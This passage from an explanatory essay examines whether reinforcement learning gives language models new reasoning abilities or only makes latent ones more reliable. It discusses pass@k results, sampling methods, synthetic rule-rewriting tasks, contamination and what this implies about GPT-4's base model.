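This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model's average pass@1 on these problems was already 23.5%. It solved most of them fairly often and happened to miss them in one test. The result shows that testing a model with a single answer can badly underestimate its ability, but it doesn't show that the model has abilities that very rarely appear.

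Some of the apparent gain in mathematics came from better formatting. Du and colleagues trained another small model and scored its answers twice, once requiring special tags around the result and once ignoring the format. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% with the tags required, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% with format ignored, so the model had mainly learned to present its answers properly. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy with format ignored to about 41%, so the model also got better at solving problems.

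### Getting the gains without the training

If later training only makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as probable as another became sixteen times as probable.

The effect differs from making each next token more predictable. Suppose a model gives one complete answer a probability of 40%, and gives 30% each to two others that begin with the same word. A method based only on next-token probabilities will favor that shared first word, because its total is 60%. Raising the probabilities of the whole answers to the fourth power gives 0.0256 for the first and 0.0081 for each of the others. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the first answer has a 61% chance.

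A computer can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The program writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and usually keeps the version to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block, with no information about whether the answer is correct.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the sampling method raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. On a programming test, the sampling method did slightly better than reinforcement learning, which had used only mathematics for training. The sampling method used about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Making each next token more predictable alone raised accuracy on MATH500 to 69.0%, which is about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning,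 with almost no extra computation.

The sampling method gave no consistent improvement on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised a newer Qwen model's accuracy from 10% to 19.3%. With the sampling method, more of the long answers ended in repetition or without a result.

The researchers then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, in imitation of the trained model's habit of checking itself, cut accuracy by more than half. So the base model could write most of each answer,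 but it needed the trained model to choose a small number of tokens. Because it could not make those choices reliably by itself, it is hard to call the ability wholly latent.

Putting examples in the prompt had a similar limit. In one of Du and colleagues' comparisons, a few worked examples raised a base model's score on school word problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as training did. On MATH500, the examples recovered only about a third of the gain from training.

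### Cases where training added something

The strongest evidence for new ability comes from tasks that researchers design themselves, because they know exactly what the base model was trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small Transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens.

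Solving the hardest strings one step at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as using the two rules above to turn "bae" straight into "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing even with 1,024 samples per problem, while the trained model solved problems within 16 samples. The researchers knew the rules, so they could check every step. They found that the trained model increasingly used valid shortcuts absent from its original training.

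A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, and the task of simplifying logical circuits. The model first learned single simplifying steps from examples. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts. Before, it had rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. It also used a shortcut that the training had never demonstrated or required.

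Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model supplies ingredients and reinforcement learning builds them into procedures. The token limit sharpens the contrast, since a base model with more room might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. But finding a valid shortcut is still an achievement beyond recall, just as proving a useful lemma takes more than remembering the axioms. The original training also mattered. When it showed reductions mostly in isolation instead of in long chains, the later training did not reliably produce shortcuts.

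*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that the training improves simple skills until longer chains of reasoning become possible. As in the earlier example of a twenty-step cyberattack, a modest gain in reliability at each step can let a model complete a chain it almost never completed before.

Results on more practical tasks vary. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, it outperformed its starting model at every *k*, scoring 96.3% at pass@256 against the starting model's 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed in 256 attempts, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

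Longer training is another possible source of new ability. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project which reported that prolonged training let a model solve problems its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. But *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested 20 trained models, including a later version, ProRL v2, and found little sign of this on physics and mathematics. Yang divided each model's gain into finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's gain on physics came entirely from finishing within the limit.

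All 20 of Yang's models started from versions that could already reason at length, so comparing them can't show what had turned a raw base model into a reasoning model. The effect of reinforcement learning can depend a good deal on the starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying it directly to a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school word problems. When the model had first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

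### When training adds ability

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and measured pass@128.

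On problems of the familiar lengths, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems it raised both, provided that the practice problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could do reliably. The improvement extended even to problems with 15 to 20 operations. So, in their account, reinforcement learning adds ability when two conditions hold:

- The original training has not already covered the task heavily.
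- The practice problems are at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

They also tested whether a skill would carry over to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The skill did not carry over when examples of the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the original training data. When simple examples made up 1%, reinforcement learning could extend the skill to the hardest problems in that setting.

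This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which are common on the internet, while Abdulsalam and colleagues tested rewriting rules that no model could have been trained on before. One weakness is that the models in *On the Interplay* already had a pass@128 close to 100% on the familiar problems, so training had almost no room to raise it. The same ceiling affects MATH500, where the Qwen base model that Yue and colleagues trained had a pass@256 of 96%.

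### Lucky guesses, leaked answers and rare successes

Large values of *k* give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the two curves still crossed. The team also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are tiny, but the programming results support the same conclusion, since guessing will almost never produce a program that passes every test.

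Contamination is harder to rule out. The AIME 2024 problems were online months before the Qwen2.5 models came out, so a base model that solves one of them once in a thousand tries may be partly recalling a published solution. A memorised answer would then look like latent ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by generating separate data for each stage of training, and they also graded every step of the reasoning. Their models still showed no gain at pass@128 on familiar tasks, so the pattern can occur without contamination, though the ceiling on their scores may have contributed to it.

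Calling an ability "latent" also makes sense only if the number of attempts is limited. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write any solution if *k* were large enough. Even 1,024 failed attempts cannot prove that an ability is absent, and the same is true of failures in the tests of autonomy. It is more useful to ask how many attempts someone could realistically make and whether they would recognise a success.

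A rare success is useful only if a program or an expert can pick it out from dozens of bad answers. Reliability matters even more for autonomous work. If a task has five stages and nobody checks the work between them, a model that completes each stage 2% of the time will finish about three in a billion attempts, while one that completes each stage 60% of the time will finish about 8%. Training that only improves reliability can therefore turn a harmless model into one capable of long-range planning or autonomous action. Pass@k is more relevant to misuse, where a person can pick out the answer that works.

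### The step from these models to GPT-4

Most of these experiments used small open models from 2024 and 2025, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and some used even smaller ones trained on artificial data. Outsiders can't run these experiments on GPT-4's base model, so any conclusion about GPT-4 is an inference.

The main exception on size is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It reported a "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve grew, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase. The paper describes discovery as unlocking dormant pathways, which is consistent with the view that the ability was already there. After the first stage of training, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.2% for a model with 104 billion parameters. A stronger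 base model therefore seems to give reinforcement learning more to work with, which is some reason to think that GPT-4 had more latent ability than the small Qwen models did.

However, GPT-4's training data mostly stopped in September 2021, while newer base models may have learned from step-by-step solutions that other language models wrote. Some abilities that look latent in a Qwen model may therefore have come from text that did not exist when OpenAI collected GPT-4's data. AI companies have probably also taken reinforcement learning well beyond most of these experiments, so the small gains in Yang's study may underestimate what it added to the leading models of 2026.

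GPT-4's base model could probably already solve many school and contest problems that it usually got wrong. The experiments give much less reason to think that it could have produced the research mathematics of 2026 in any practical number of attempts. The results of Abdulsalam and colleagues are probably a better guide to that kind of work, and they suggest that GPT-4 had many of the necessary skills but would have needed further training to combine them.
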